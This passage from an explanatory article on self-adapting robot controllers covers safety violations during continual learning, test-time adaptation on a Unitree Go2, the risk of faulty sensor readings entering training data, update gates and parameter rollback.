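The most worrying result for a self-adapting robot is that safety violations generally rose at the start of a new task, for every method the researchers plotted over time. With CPO, the arm tipped the mug much more when its task switched from the faucet to the button, although the rule about the mug was the same. This happened again when the button task returned. Safe EWC avoided this spike in violations, but the arm got much less of its tasks done.

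One of their checks also shows how easily a safety term can fail. When they moved Safe EWC's penalty from the reward to the training loss, the cheetah's cost rose from 393 to 6,423. They suggest that the penalty was too weak there, but the reward, forgetting and cost are identical to those of PPO with EWC to the last decimal, so it probably had no effect. Once recorded, a cost doesn't change with the policy's parameters, so adding it to the loss doesn't affect training.

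All of this took place in simulation with "soft" limits, which a robot may break but is penalized for breaking. The learning program was also told exactly when each task began. A real robot would have to rely on an alarm to detect changes, and if the alarm missed one, a program using EWC would never store the parameters it was supposed to protect.

### When old skills survive

Alfarra, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation For Robot Policies*, found no forgetting in walking robots that adapted without measuring any reward. Their methods keep the critic from the original training, freeze it, and adjust the policy so that the critic rates its actions more highly:

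```
QMAX     maximise the average of Q(o, π(o))
TEMPO    maximise the average of Q(o, π(o)) + λ·H(o, π(o))
```

Here, o is a recent observation, π(o) is the policy's action, and Q is the critic's estimate of future reward. TEMPO, the improved version, adds H, the spread of the critic's estimate, to discourage actions about which the critic is overconfident. It also trains more often on the observations the critic rates worst.

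In simulation, the researchers made the conditions steadily harder by adding weight to the robot's calf or torso. They then returned it to flat ground with no extra weight and stopped the updates. With both methods, the robot immediately walked as well as it had before it adapted.

They also tested TEMPO on a real Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, with weight plates on two of its legs. After the robot adapted for four minutes using only its own computer, its average score for following speed commands rose from 89.8 to 98.7 out of 150, and it improved on all five commands. Each trial lasted only three seconds, and the real-robot results don't include a return to walking without the weights.

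The two studies are compatible. Coursey and colleagues removed whole legs and trained for a million steps at a time. The Go2 ran at 50 steps a second and updated its policy once every 128 steps, so it made at most 94 updates in four minutes. With the optimiser and learning rate that Alfarra and colleagues used, those updates would change a typical parameter by no more than about 0.0005. A gait for slightly heavier legs is also close to the normal gait, so learning it need not damage the normal one.

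The frozen critic may also help, because it keeps any penalty for falling that was in the original reward, and retraining the policy can't remove it. But the critic is then the only source of feedback, and Alfarra and colleagues acknowledge that adaptation may suffer if it is badly wrong in the new conditions. They used reward to measure whether normal walking had returned, so the result doesn't show whether the robot stayed within a separate limit, such as a maximum force on its joints.

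As an extra precaution, the researchers penalized the policy for differing from the original, which works much like leakage. With a 4-kilogram weight on the robot's calf, the return fell from 16.8 without the penalty to 15.6 with the strongest one. In a comparable test, the return was 15.3 with no adaptation, so the strongest penalty removed most of the benefit of adapting.

### Readings that should not become training data

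Anyone who can influence the sensors of a robot that retrains itself can influence its training. The effect of a false reading on a fixed controller usually ends soon after the reading does, but if the controller retrains, the effect can remain in its parameters. False readings can also be accidental. The arcing motor on the X-15 put noise into every telemetry channel for 166 seconds, and a robot that recorded 20 steps a second would have stored 3,320 bad steps in that time.

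The alarm makes this problem worse. Under Domberg and Schildbach's rule, a large enough prediction error starts retraining and excludes all earlier data. A sensor fault could therefore trigger retraining and also supply most of the data the robot learns from.

Which data the robot keeps also matters. The Go2's memory holds 16,000 observations, so a simple queue would replace them all in a little over five minutes. TEMPO instead discards the observations that the critic rates best. If a broken sensor made the robot appear to be in constant trouble, those readings could stay in memory long after a mechanic had replaced the sensor.

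Developers can limit the effect of any one reading by capping its error. In a batch of 100 errors, one that is wrong by 100 units shifts the average by 1. Capping every error at 3 units reduces that shift to at most about 0.03. The cap doesn't stop a small, steady bias, which the program can't distinguish from a real change in the robot's surroundings.

Detecting a steady bias requires a second source of information that doesn't share the fault. The program could compare the wheels' speed with the camera's view of the track, and set the data aside when the two don't match. It should also record the sensor and time for each training example, so that engineers can remove the bad ones later. Developers can authenticate the connections between sensors and computer to guard against deliberate interference, but this won't help if someone changes the scene in front of a working camera.

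### Testing an update before the robot uses it

An update gate is a check that new data or parameters must pass before they take effect. *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate for data. The system plans tabletop tasks, such as moving a drink near a laptop, and a vision-language model inspects each plan before the robot carries it out. If the model rejects a plan, it writes a correction and lists the safety rules that apply. A reviewer must approve the correction before the system trains on it. After three failed inspections, the system prompts a person for help.

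The gate stops some bad corrections, but the reviewer works from the same image and task description as the inspector, so a misleading image could cause both to make mistakes. The approved corrections also retrain the inspector, so a mistake that passes the gate can weaken the next inspection. A safer design would keep the inspector, the reviewer or both fixed.

For a robot like ANYmal, the gate also has to check the new parameters. DreamerV3 makes this easier because the policy trains in imagination. A program could train a copy of the policy while the old one, or a cautious fallback, controls the robot. It would then run the copy on recorded situations, including rare ones such as being close to a wall, and compare its commands with those of a controller that engineers trust. The next step would be a slow trial with the safety filter switched on.

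A separate simulator that includes a range of faults is a better test of the retrained copy of the policy than the robot's own world model. The copy may have learned to exploit the world model's mistakes, so the program should not rely only on the copy's score in that model.

Gating slows learning because the robot can't discover what a new policy does until it uses that policy. The model car might need several rounds of driving, training and testing. But if it took four rounds of 10,000 steps, engineers would have four controllers to test instead of 625. The Go2 experiment suggests that a robot could instead adapt for a few minutes in a safe area and then work with fixed parameters.

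Some bad updates will still pass, so the robot needs a way to undo them. A program can save the old parameters and restore them if the robot falls or the safety filter intervenes more often than before. The filter's interventions are a better trigger than the adapted model's prediction error, because training is designed to reduce that error. If the old policy can't handle the fault either, the robot needs to switch to its fallback.

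A full rollback restores the earlier parameters and the alarm's old limits, and removes the suspect data from the replay buffer. If bad data caused the problem and stays in the buffer, the next round of training could produce much the same controller again.
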